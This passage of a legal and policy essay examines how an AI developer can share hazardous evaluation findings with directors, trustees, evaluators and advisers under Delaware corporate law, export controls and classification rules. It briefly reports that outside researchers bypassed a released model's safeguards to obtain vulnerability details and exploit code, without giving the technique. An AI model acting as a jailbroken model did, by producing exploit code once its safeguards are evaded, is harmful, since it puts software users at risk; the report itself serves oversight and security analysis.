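The number of people with access becomes especially important at SL3, because anyone who can copy the weights is a potential insider threat. RAND advised developers to reduce that number and to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems. Anthropic recommends industry-wide security at roughly SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to make new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. It doesn't promise to meet that standard itself if its competitors don't.

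A thief who can run the model gains much more than one who has only a written finding. If stealing the weights would do 100 times as much harm as stealing a report, then giving them to a person with a 0.1% chance of leaking is as bad, in expected harm, as giving the report to a person with a 10% chance. (The 100 is again only illustrative.)

A strict rule is also easier to enforce for weights than for written findings. Weight files are enormous, so a developer can limit how much data leaves its systems and watch for a large transfer. It can also nearly always avoid sharing the weights by letting the evaluator use the model on the developer's own machines. In the Mythos case, for example, Anthropic could cut off people who were only using the model. No software can stop a trustee from remembering the name of a pathogen and repeating it elsewhere, so the developer has to decide carefully which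 written findings each person reads.

### Dividing the material in the example case

The developer in the example case should first put its two findings in separate compartments. The evaluator can check the pathogen transcripts without learning which software has the unpatched flaw. If the developer also wants an outside opinion on the flaw, it can ask a different specialist.

A single summary that leaves out the names of the pathogen and the software would be enough for the director and both trustees. The cleared trustee needs no more detail than the London trustee, because they have the same job. It is less clear how much the adviser needs. To give an opinion on the risk analysis, the adviser needs the scores and a description of the tests, and may also need to read some of the transcripts if the analysis depends on how a few experts interpreted them. The adviser also has a second client,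 which raises the separate question of whether the developer can trust them.

Suppose ten employees have the pathogen transcripts, the yearly chance of a leak is about 1%, and the evaluator would have a 2% chance of leaking them in a year. Showing them to her would raise the total risk to about 3%. Showing them to all five overseers would raise it to 10.5% if each posed the same risk. In return for the evaluator's access, the developer would find out whether its most alarming result is true. It could reduce the added risk by having her read the transcripts on a managed laptop and ending her access when the tests are finished.

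## Directors' right to information and management's claim of hazard

The director in the example case may need only a summary, but the law lets him ask for more. Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives every director of a Delaware corporation the right to examine its books and records for a purpose reasonably related to his position as a director. If the company refuses, he can sue in the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. He first has to show only that he is a director, that he asked for the records and that the company refused. The company then has to prove that his purpose is improper.

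A stockholder is in a weaker position than a director because she has to prove that her purpose is proper before she can see most records. Finding out whether a model is safe to release is plainly part of a director's job, but a company could deny him access to the records if it had good evidence that he planned to pass the transcripts to a competitor.

The right covers records, so it would let the director read test results but probably wouldn't let him question the model or take away a copy of its weights. The court can also limit an inspection or attach conditions to it. Instead of refusing outright, a developer with a real hazard could therefore ask, for example, that the director read the transcripts on its premises and make no copies.

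### *Kalisman v. Friedman*

The Court of Chancery set out how far these rights go in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013). Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of the investment firm that was its largest stockholder. He sued other directors over transactions they had approved, and they refused to give him legal advice that the board had received. The court largely sided with Kalisman, calling a director's right to information "essentially unfettered". It explained that a company's lawyers normally act for all the directors jointly, so the company can't use privilege to withhold legal advice from one of them.

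The court recognised three limits:

- **A prior agreement.** The director may have accepted a restriction on his access before the dispute began.
- **An openly formed special committee.** The board may have given the matter to a committee without him, with his knowledge, and that committee can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice to itself.
- **Sufficient adversity.** The director and the company may have become such clear opponents that he could no longer reasonably expect the board's lawyers to be acting for him.

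All three concern privileged information. A transcript of a model answering questions about a pathogen is not legal advice, so a developer withholding one on these grounds would have to argue by analogy.

The analogy works best when directors have agreed to the limits in advance. A developer could ask each new director to accept reading hazardous transcripts only under supervision, or leaving them to a named committee. It would have to do this well before it had a finding to hide, because a director who first hears of the rule the week before a release hasn't agreed to it.

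A board could also decide openly to have a committee read the hazardous details and report to the other directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But having a safety committee doesn't by itself take away the other directors' rights, and a committee made up only of people who favour the release would be a poor substitute for those directors.

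The adversity limit is a bad fit because it depends on a conflict between the director and the company, while the danger of a transcript depends on what is in it. A director who wants to delay a release has not become the company's opponent, since disagreeing with executives is part of his job. If he threatened to post the transcript online, the company wouldn't need the adversity limit, because it could show that his purpose was improper.

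None of the three limits allows executives to decide on their own what a director may read. In litigation over the office-rental company WeWork in 2020, the Court of Chancery rejected a claim that management could withhold the company's privileged documents from a special committee of its directors. In many companies the chief executive also sits on the board, so if management refused to share a finding, one director who had read it would be stopping the others from reading it.

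Neither *Kalisman* nor the WeWork case involved information that could hurt people outside the company. A judge ruling on a pathogen transcript would have reason to be more careful and could set conditions on the director's access.

### The case for restricting a director

Courts can give directors wide access to company information because directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality. But if a leaked transcript helped someone cause an epidemic, suing the director who leaked it wouldn't repair the harm. A thief could also steal the transcript from a director who hadn't breached the duty.

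A developer can also argue that the most hazardous part of a finding is unrelated to the director's work. The statute requires a purpose related to his position, and the company could say he has none for reading a finished protocol produced by the model. The protocol would not help him decide how to vote, unless perhaps he is a virologist. This is probably management's best argument, but it doesn't apply to the scores, the weaknesses of the tests or the objections of staff.

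The board has general authority over the company's affairs, so it can set rules for how directors handle sensitive files. It might require them to use a managed laptop or forbid copies. A court would probably accept such rules if they applied to every director and still let each of them do the job. If the board adopted a rule the day after one director asked an awkward question, and the rule affected only him, it would look like an attempt to keep information from him.

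### The duty to oversee and the limits of relying on a summary

The director's strongest reason for insisting is that the law also gives him duties. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has a system for getting important information to them. The Delaware Supreme Court applied this to product safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report such warnings to it. The court let a stockholder's lawsuit against the directors proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream.

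In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors to proceed after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The plaintiffs alleged, among other things, that the board had left managers to choose which safety information to pass on. An AI developer's board would be in much the same position if it let executives withhold any finding they considered hazardous. The executives would also be taking a risk themselves, because the court held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that a company's officers have oversight duties too, including a duty to report serious warning signs upwards.

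These cases are less helpful to a director who wants the raw transcripts. A plaintiff has to show that directors acted in bad faith, which is very hard if the board has a safety committee, regular reports and outside evaluators. A board can have all of these without any director reading a model's advice about a pathogen. Successful claims have also usually involved broken laws. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, partly because the stockholders hadn't shown that the company had violated any law. An AI company can have a very dangerous model without violating any law, though California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, may make a violation easier to find.

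Directors also have a defence under section 141(e) of the Delaware statute if they rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. A director who relies on someone's work must reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's competence. Boards need this protection because nobody expects a director to repeat every test.

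The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent in approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting. They had relied largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not asked how he arrived at the price. The court said that section 141(e) protects "good faith, not blind, reliance".

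A director has good reason to ask questions when he gets one paragraph from executives eager to release a model and knows that outside testers disagree with them. He doesn't have to become an expert in virology to get answers. If the evaluator in the example case reads the transcripts and writes an honest report for the board, the director can rely on it under section 141(e), provided the company chose her carefully. Far fewer people then have to see the hazardous material, and the board no longer depends only on the executives' account.

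Suing for the records could take weeks or months, even though the court handles these cases faster than ordinary lawsuits, and the model in the example case is nearly ready. The director would do better to ask for the evidence at a board meeting, propose a delay until it arrives and have his objection recorded in the minutes. The threat of a lawsuit still helps him, because the company's lawyers will know they would have to prove that his purpose was improper.

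### Trustees and the limits of a contract

A trustee who doesn't sit on the board has no right to information under section 220(d). Her access depends on the company's charter and her contract with the company. The most detailed example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The charter gives the trustees advance notice of certain important board actions. A separate agreement lets them request any information "reasonably appropriate to the accomplishment of the Trust's purpose". Since that purpose is to make sure Anthropic develops AI responsibly, a dangerous-capability finding would be hard to exclude.

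The company can refuse some requests. Morley and colleagues give protecting customers' confidential information and avoiding expense or effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit as examples of permitted reasons. They don't mention danger to the public, but since these are only examples, the agreement may allow other reasons. They also don't explain who decides when the company and the trustees disagree. A trustee has to rely on the wording of her agreement, whereas a director can rely on a statute that puts the burden on the company.

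That wording can also change without her consent. According to Morley and colleagues, a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the Trust's powers, including its agreements with the company, even if the trustees object. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's 2026 share-sale documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Trustees serve one-year terms. Her fellow trustees decide whether to reappoint her, but they must consult the chief executive before they appoint anyone, which gives executives a chance to complain about her questions.

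Her real leverage is over the directors. The Trust can remove those it elects (NDTV Profit), so directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to see that she gets an answer. She may also be able to get information through them. The court in *Kalisman* observed that a stockholder can generally see what a director sees if that director is the stockholder's acknowledged representative on the board. The Trust is a stockholder, with a single special share before the planned listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). But the directors it elects are supposed to serve the whole company and its mission, so a judge might not regard them as the Trust's representatives.

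As a stockholder, the Trust could also try the ordinary inspection right, but Delaware narrowed that right considerably in March 2025. Stockholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. With narrow exceptions, they can inspect only a fixed list of formal documents, such as the charter, board minutes, financial statements and materials the board received in connection with its decisions. A trustee might therefore get the slides the directors saw before a release, but probably not transcripts that stayed with the technical staff.

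The new list may also affect how developers share findings with directors. If a developer puts a hazardous transcript in the board's papers for a vote, a stockholder could later ask for it. The developer could insist on confidentiality and remove anything unrelated to the stockholder's purpose, but it would be safer to leave the transcript out of the papers and let directors who need it inspect it separately.

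### What Anthropic has promised its trustees

Anthropic's safety policy gives the trustees more than the 2023 description of their contract does. Anthropic sends them its risk reports. In April 2026 it also made its briefings of the trustees a formal requirement and authorised them to request an external review and approve the reviewers. The briefings must cover model training, capability evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. The findings in the example case would fall within those subjects, though the policy doesn't specify how much detail a briefing must contain.

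The power to request a review may be more useful than a right to read transcripts. A trustee with no scientific training could ask for a private review of the biology section and help choose someone competent to do it. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Once a model has passed the threshold for automating AI research, the trustees can also force a full external review by declaring that the public risk report leaves out too much for a reader to assess the danger.

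However, Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, and the board can change it after consulting the trustees, whether or not they agree. The board also gets quarterly updates on staff reports of violations and prompt notice of any confirmed report that involves a serious safety risk, but the policy contains no similar commitment to the Trust. Trustees might therefore have to ask about problems that directors would hear about automatically.

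For years outsiders could not check the terms of the Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that nobody could tell how large a majority of stockholders could override the trustees. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the terms were still secret. Four days later Anthropic filed its registration statement for a stock market listing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the trust agreement among the exhibits, so it now appears to be public. Rijo doesn't separately list the agreement on information requests, which may still be private.

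### OpenAI's safety committee, observers and advisers

OpenAI has a different arrangement, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company that makes its models. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California about the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can review the company's safety practices and require changes, up to halting a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was to sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. Under the memorandum of understanding with California, he may observe all meetings of the company's board and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

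Kolter's right as an observer to see the directors' papers therefore won't reveal a finding that executives keep from the directors. His committee's power over releases makes up for much of this weakness, because the committee can block a release until it gets the test results. That will usually put more pressure on a company with a launch date than a lawsuit over records would.

Most board observers have no such power. They attend under a contract, often one that an investor negotiated, and companies commonly keep the right to exclude them or withhold papers to protect privilege or avoid a conflict of interest. In 2019 a federal appeals court held in *Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* that two non-voting observers did not perform functions similar to those of directors, partly because they didn't owe stockholders a director's duty of loyalty. A developer that admits an observer should get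 a written promise of confidentiality, since it can't rely on that duty.

Advisers and evaluators are entitled to see what their contracts promise them. If the developer refuses to show them more, they can decline to give an opinion or say that their access was inadequate. An adviser who expects to need transcripts should ask for access to them before signing.

### Applying the law to the director and the trustees

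The director in the example case is legally entitled to the upper layers of the findings and to any record of staff dissent, and the developer could not justify withholding these by calling them hazardous. If he then asks for the transcripts because he doubts the summary, the developer should offer him the evaluator's report and, if that doesn't satisfy him, a supervised reading. It could fairly refuse to show him a finished protocol. A court might disagree, but the developer could at least explain why a director has no use for one.

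Section 220(d) gives a director wider access than need-to-know alone would justify. The director decides what to ask for, and the company has to justify a refusal, whereas a security officer might say he should see the transcripts only if his vote depends on them. He would still be wise not to ask for everything, because he would take on some of the risk of a leak in return for material he probably can't interpret.

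The two trustees have the same rights, which depend on what the developer's charter and contracts promise. A Top Secret clearance gives the cleared trustee no extra right to a private company's files. If the developer has copied Anthropic's arrangements, both trustees can ask for the findings, expect a briefing on them and request an outside review. If it has promised them nothing beyond the power to elect directors, they can only ask for the findings and replace directors who won't help. The London trustee's British citizenship doesn't reduce her contractual rights, but US export law may forbid the developer from sending her some of what it has promised.

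## Export controls and overseers who are foreign nationals

Under US law, a conversation in a San Francisco office can be an export if one of the people in the room is a foreign national, even if nothing leaves the country. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department enforces through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They cover ordinary commercial products as well as "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS can fine a company for an unintentional violation, and a person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

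### How showing someone a document becomes an export

The US deemed-export rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The rule is settled law, and defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under it for decades, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out. How it applies to an overseer depends on a series of definitions.

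Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and it can take any form, including speech. Source code is a program as people write and read it. The compiled version that a computer runs doesn't count for deemed exports. A statement that a model beat human experts on a virology test is neither technology nor source code, because nobody could make anything with it.

Most technology can go to most countries without a licence. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a classification number and a reason for control, and a chart shows which countries that reason makes a licence necessary for. Many entries cover only technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the features that put the item on the list, so they usually don't cover general laboratory techniques. Unlisted technology still needs a licence in some cases, for example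 if the exporter knows that the recipient will use it to make biological weapons.

A release happens only when the foreign person learns the technology, whether by reading a document, inspecting an object or talking to someone. If an overseer could open a file but never does, nothing in it has been released to her, so a log of the files she opened is useful evidence of what was released. But a developer that gives her a password so that she can read a file needs the same permission it would need to send her the contents.

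A foreign person is anyone who isn't a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The evaluator in the example case is therefore a foreign person, no matter how long she has worked in the United States on her visa, but would stop being one once she became a permanent resident. Under the EAR, a foreign person's country is the one where they most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residency. BIS would therefore treat someone born in Iran who later became British as British.

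The EAR does not cover published information, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it further. A similar exclusion applies to fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Under the EAR, a developer could therefore post a dangerous transcript on the internet without a licence, yet might need one to show the same transcript to a single trustee. A developer that keeps a finding secret because it is hazardous also keeps it subject to export law, a problem officials faced with the bird flu papers. An overseer of any nationality can read a public system card, but the passages that the developer cut from it for safety are the most likely to need a licence.

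### The rise and fall of the control on model weights

For most of 2025 and 2026 the control list had an entry for model weights, number 4E091. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted advanced chips. *The Parting Blow* (National Law Review, 2025) describes these as the first US export controls on AI models. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. It excluded published weights and the weights of any model trained with less computing than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would rise as developers released better open models.

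A company needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. BIS would presume approval of applications for Britain and 16 other favoured foreign destinations, and denial for any other country, including India. "Permanent regular employees" of companies based in the favoured countries or the United States were exempt from the deemed-export rule. That exemption might not have helped the London trustee, who isn't an employee. The evaluator might have qualified through her job, if a US nonprofit counted as a company.

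Commerce never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it had told its staff not to. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the announcement a year later. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) noted that the rule would nonetheless remain legally in effect until Commerce formally withdrew it.

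The Commerce Department removed export control 4E091 in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, so earlier advice about needing a 4E091 licence is out of date. The rule is mostly about foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that it removes both 4E091 and a related control on weights produced abroad.

No entry on the control list now specifically covers the weights of advanced models. The developer could probably send them to London without a licence, unless another entry covered them or BIS sent the developer a letter requiring one. Sending them would still be reckless because of the security risks that arise whenever anyone holds a copy. BIS can also quickly impose a requirement that isn't on the list, as the June 2026 letters to Anthropic show.

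### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

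At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. BIS uses these letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that the order also covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

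Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including US citizens. It objected that the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In its view, recalling models over such findings would essentially stop all releases of new frontier models if the same standard applied to every company.

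On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Lawyers at Mayer Brown noted on Mondaq that the letter didn't extend the same relief to Fable 5. So for four days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could apparently work with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not with Fable 5.

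Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Its letter to Anthropic, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), expressly included deemed exports. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Every weaker model the company had tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, however, wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

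The episode shows that overseers can lose access suddenly. An evaluator with Indian citizenship who was testing Mythos 5 on 12 June would have had to stop, even if she was working in San Francisco. The exemption two weeks later would have helped her only if her employer was one of the trusted partners. A developer may not know the nationalities of its hundreds of millions of users, but it can ask five overseers for theirs. It can also agree in advance which US citizen would take over an evaluation if it received a similar letter.

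### Whether the government had the power

The first letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an EAR provision that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

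Mayer Brown's lawyers called the action unprecedented for several reasons. Commerce had previously tried to control weights, but never a model itself. The EAR control technology, but the letter didn't identify any item whose development, production or use required the models. The military-intelligence provision covers particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person, including Britons and Canadians. The lawyers accepted, however, that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

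Their main objection concerned remote access, in which the user receives the model's answers but not its weights. BIS had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and companies had relied on those opinions ever since. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

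Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Anthropic negotiated instead. Since Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

The November chip rule makes it harder to assume that BIS will return to its old position. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that rent more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the bill in Congress, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and that the bill still hasn't become law. The rule doesn't regulate an overseer's use of a model, but it suggests that BIS now thinks it can control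 some kinds of remote use without a new statute.

No general rule currently requires a licence merely to let a foreign person use an AI model. The government has asserted the power to impose such a requirement on one company by letter, though lawyers have good reason to doubt that it has this power. A developer that received such a letter would still have to obey it while challenging it.

### When a model's answer is controlled technology

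A foreign overseer who needs no licence to use a model may still need one to receive some of its outputs. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that a model's output can sometimes be export-controlled technology, depending on the exchange. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons could therefore release controlled information to whoever runs the test. This is a legal argument, not a ruling by a court or by BIS, but it follows naturally from the definitions. If a scientist's written instructions would need a licence, the same instructions written by a model probably would too.

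The control list covers many dangerous pathogens and toxins, as well as technology for developing or producing them. BIS generally requires a licence to send that technology to any country, including close allies. The list has similar entries for chemicals that can be turned into weapons and for some of the equipment used to make them. To decide whether the pathogen transcripts in the example case are covered, the developer would have to establish whether the pathogen is on the list and whether the model's advice is specific to developing or producing it. General advice on keeping cell cultures free of contamination probably wouldn't be covered.

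It is harder to tell whether the advice is already public. Models learn largely from published material, and an answer that repeats a textbook falls outside the EAR just as the textbook does. But a useful answer might combine facts from thirty published papers into a procedure that none of them contains, and that procedure is arguably unpublished. I expect a cautious lawyer would treat it as unpublished, though a defendant could reasonably argue the opposite.

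How a transcript is classified also depends on whether its content is correct, because a procedure that doesn't work is hardly information that anyone needs to produce a pathogen. The developer may therefore be unable to classify a transcript until an expert has checked it, and in the example case the best-placed expert is an Indian citizen. The developer should have a US citizen or permanent resident with the right background read the transcript first.

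A foreign trustee can almost certainly read a finding's verdict, its scores and an account of staff disagreements without a licence, because these contain no instructions. A manager who withholds a whole report because of export controls should be able to identify the passage that causes the problem and the list entry that covers it. If he can't give a classification number or produce a letter from BIS, the trustee has good reason to doubt him.

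### The stricter rules for weapons

Some outputs could fall under a second set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. These cover items on the US Munitions List and the "technical data" needed to design, make or use them. The list includes chemical warfare agents and certain pathogens modified or prepared in ways that make them better weapons. A model's instructions for growing a listed pathogen might therefore be EAR technology, while instructions for weaponising it might be ITAR technical data.

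The ITAR are stricter about nationality. The State Department treats a release of technical data as an export to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A release to someone born an Iranian citizen who later became British would count as an export to both countries. A company also needs a licence or a specific exemption for nearly every foreign country. An exemption for Britain and Australia has existed since 2024, but it covers only approved recipients and excludes a list of especially sensitive technology, so the London trustee shouldn't count on it. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens.

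Developers can't always tell which set of export-control rules an answer will fall under until the model writes it. Just Security suggests that developers may have to keep some foreign employees out of tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers, while still letting them use the model for other work. The same approach would suit overseers who are foreign nationals.

### Exclusions for people who fix software flaws

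The cyber finding in the example case could be controlled because the control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning software designed to get past a computer's defences and then take data or run an outsider's instructions. A plain description of a flaw may not count as such technology, but a working explanation of how to exploit it might.

Before BIS introduced these controls in 2022, security researchers had warned for years that strict rules would stop them from reporting flaws to foreign software makers. The controls on this technology therefore don't apply to vulnerability disclosure, which means finding a flaw and discussing it with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. They also don't apply to cyber incident response, which means giving such people the information they need to deal with an attack.

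The developer can thus send full details of the flaw to a software maker in Germany without a licence. The same exclusion doesn't naturally cover the London trustee, because she won't be fixing the flaw, but she may not need it. A separate licence exception for many cybersecurity exports allows most transfers to private people in friendly countries, as long as the exporter has no reason to think that someone will use the information to break into computers without permission. The trustee and the evaluator would probably both qualify. For this finding, the danger of a leak is a better reason for caution than export law.

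### Technology control plans

A company that regularly employs foreign nationals near controlled technology usually has a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may see what and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The plan lets most people work normally and isolates the few tasks that need a licence.

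An AI developer has to adapt this, because its model can generate controlled information that wasn't in any file. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends logging what people ask internal models and what the models answer. Such a log would help the developer detect a violation and report it to the government. It would also put every hazardous answer in one place, so the developer would have to protect it as carefully as the transcripts.

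When a task does need a licence, the company applies separately for each foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the information will reach unauthorised people. They can approve the application on condition that the company follows its plan. Until they decide, the person must not have access to the controlled material. A developer a few weeks from release may not get an answer in time, so it should apply when it appoints a foreign evaluator, before it has any alarming findings.

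### The London trustee and the evaluator

If the pathogen transcripts do contain technology on the Commerce Control List, where each person reads them affects the kind of export, but a licence check is needed wherever that is.

| Activity | London trustee | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcripts in San Francisco | Deemed export to Britain | Deemed export to India |
| Reading them in London | Export to Britain | Export to Britain, followed by a release to an Indian citizen there |
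| Using the model in San Francisco | No general licence rule for access; a controlled answer would be a deemed export to Britain | No general licence rule for access; a controlled answer would be a deemed export to India |
| Using the model from London | Access disputed, as the June letters showed; a controlled answer would be an export to Britain | Access disputed in the same way; a controlled answer would raise the same issues as reading in London |

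The rules on reading transcripts are settled once it is clear that the transcripts contain controlled technology. The entries on using the model depend on the argument that a new answer from the model can itself be controlled technology, and no court has settled that question.

The London trustee would still be a foreign person in San Francisco, so flying her there wouldn't avoid the export rules. Sending her an encrypted file wouldn't avoid them either, because she would need to be able to open it. Under the EAR, a company can send strongly encrypted data through most foreign countries without exporting it, provided that nobody along the way can read it, but the exemption ends when the developer gives her the means to open the file. If she then sent the contents to someone in another country, US re-export rules would apply, and British export law might too.

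Export controls can still apply to overseers who are US citizens. The director can read the transcripts in San Francisco without a licence, but if he takes them on a business trip to London, he has exported them to Britain. The case doesn't give the adviser's nationality, so the developer would have to ask.

The London trustee can still do her job, because she can read the upper layers of the findings in either city. Her contract can't override export law, but it can require the developer to tell her when it withholds something for this reason and to apply for a licence if she needs the missing part.

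The evaluator is in a worse position because her work depends on the details. With the safeguards off, she would be asking the questions most likely to produce export-controlled answers. While a licence application is pending, a colleague at the nonprofit who is a US citizen or permanent resident could put the pathogen questions to the model and read the answers, and the evaluator could design the scoring and analyse the results. This works only if the colleague knows enough biology to recognise a correct answer. If nobody at the nonprofit does, the developer has to find another qualified tester, delay the release until the licence is granted, or release the model without an outside check of its most alarming result.

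## Classified test results and overseers without clearances

Export controls stop a developer from showing some material to foreign citizens. Classification also keeps material from US citizens without a clearance, so it could shut out the director in the example case as well as the London trustee and the evaluator. But a finding isn't classified just because it is dangerous. Even if the pathogen transcripts might help someone start an epidemic, the developer could still be free to show them to an American with no clearance.

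### What makes information classified

The main rules come from the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order that Barack Obama signed. Four conditions must hold before anyone can classify information:

1. The person classifying it has the authority to do so. The president, the vice president and the heads of certain agencies have this authority, as do officials to whom they have delegated it in writing.
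2. The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
3. The information concerns one of eight subjects, which include weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security.
4. The official decides that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can describe the damage.

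The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage of any kind, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

Both findings in the example case concern subjects eligible for classification and could do great damage, but they fail the second condition because the developer produced them for itself by testing its own model. An employee can't classify a transcript by marking it "Top Secret", and sending a copy to a government agency wouldn't by itself classify the developer's original.

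The rules are different if the developer did the tests under a government contract. An employee who thinks her results need classifying must protect them as if they were already classified and send them promptly to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. She couldn't show them to an uncleared director while she waited.

*Access to Classified Information*, a 1995 White House order, requires readers of classified information to have a clearance and a need to know. They also sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government.

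Managers may use the word "classified" loosely for anything sensitive, but the three kinds of restriction work differently.

| | Company secrecy | Export control | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | Usually the Commerce or State Department | An authorised government official |
| Who may see the material | Anyone the developer chooses, within its contracts | US citizens and permanent residents, and others if the rules or a licence allow it | People with a clearance and a need to know |
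| Effect of the material becoming public | The secret is lost | Commerce's rules generally don't cover published information | A leak doesn't declassify it |

An overseer can check a claim that a document is classified. With few exceptions, a classified document must show its classification level, who classified it, why, and when the classification ends, and must mark which portions are classified. A director without a clearance can't read those portions, but can ask which agency classified them and whether the rest is available.

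### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons are an exception to the rule that the government can classify only information it has some connection with. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets out a separate category called Restricted Data, which Congress first created in 1946. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. The category includes data no matter who produced it, and no official has to classify it first, so lawyers often call such information "born secret".

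The government tested this idea in court in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months. The government then dropped the case because a newspaper had published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the Act can lawfully restrict what a private person works out independently.

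An AI model that worked out part of a weapon design from published physics would raise the same question. A developer working alone might create Restricted Data on its servers while testing for this ability, and its staff might not know enough about real weapons to recognise it. They couldn't safely send the transcript to an outside physicist to find out. The Energy Department also issues its own clearances for nuclear secrets, so the cleared trustee would have to check whether her Top Secret clearance was enough.

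### What developers learn from classified tests

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. In November 2024, Firstpost noted that the company had disclosed no findings because of the nature of the work.

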